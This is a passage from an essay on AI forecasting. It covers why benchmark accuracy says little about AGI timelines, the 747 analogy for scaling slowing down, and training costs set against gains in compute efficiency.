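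### From benchmarks to other questions

A good record of forecasting benchmarks is weak evidence of who is right on the larger questions. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as people who expected them later.

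One explanation is that the two sides often agree about benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ crucially over how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI, so both could forecast every score perfectly and still disagree. The problems in RE-Bench, for example, are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

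Forecasting skill may not carry over to other subjects either. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and agents, but he was wrong about a flood of AI propaganda and about the internet splitting into separate ideological worlds. Nardo's explanation is that the best forecasters earned their reputations by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, and that no such line exists for politics.

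AI forecasters have had similar trouble. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, FRI found about a year ago that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, than on ordinary ones. Whether language models would become generally intelligent if companies kept improving them is also a conditional question, and nobody has a record of answering questions like it.

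In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI would improve very fast, which came true, from the prediction that it would transform the world, which so far hasn't. Revenue complicates this distinction, because customers don't usually pay for benchmark scores. The three companies in Epoch AI's survey earned nearly twice what the forecasters expected. This suggests that AI was becoming useful faster than they thought, but not that it was becoming general.

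### Aeroplanes that stopped getting faster

Even a trend that has beaten every forecaster will end. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, retells the story of the Boeing 747, developed around 1965. Airliners had been getting faster for decades, and Boeing put its main effort into a supersonic one. Sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747. Supersonic flight was possible, but halving the time of an Atlantic crossing wasn't worth the expense and the noise.

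Raffel wonders whether language models will go the same way. The cost of training a leading model grows about fivefold a year, while many users already have a model that is good enough. In one example, Claude Fable built an entire framework for running an app and taking screenshots of it in order to make a two-line correction. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better.

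One reply is that a critic who expects the trend to bend has to say where and why. Someone who predicted in 1935 that airliners would stop getting faster would have been right eventually, but only after the jet engine had made them faster still. Trends can also bend upwards. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) held that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably take a breakthrough that broke the trend. Within months, new models were exceeding its author's expectations.

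Raffel argues that cost will limit scaling, which gives a rough idea of when it would slow. Raffel puts OpenAI's training costs at about $10 billion. If they grew fivefold a year, they would reach $250 billion in two years and $1.25 trillion in three. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion in July 2026, so spending growth would have to slow within a few years unless revenue kept growing extremely fast. Alexander expects the world's supply of computing power to become a bottleneck around 2028.

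Slower growth in spending would not stop progress at once. Raffel cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. If spending also grows fivefold a year and chip prices stay the same, the combined gain is 14-fold. With flat budgets, only the 2.8-fold gain would remain, about 40% of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. The pace might be even slower, because some past efficiency gains became valuable only as budgets grew.

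A slowdown of this kind would not prove the critics of language models right, however. Airliners stopped getting faster even though faster ones were technically possible. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years. LeCun and Sutton, by contrast, predict a limit that more money would not remove. If they are right, progress should stall first on tasks such as learning a job by doing it, even while companies keep spending.
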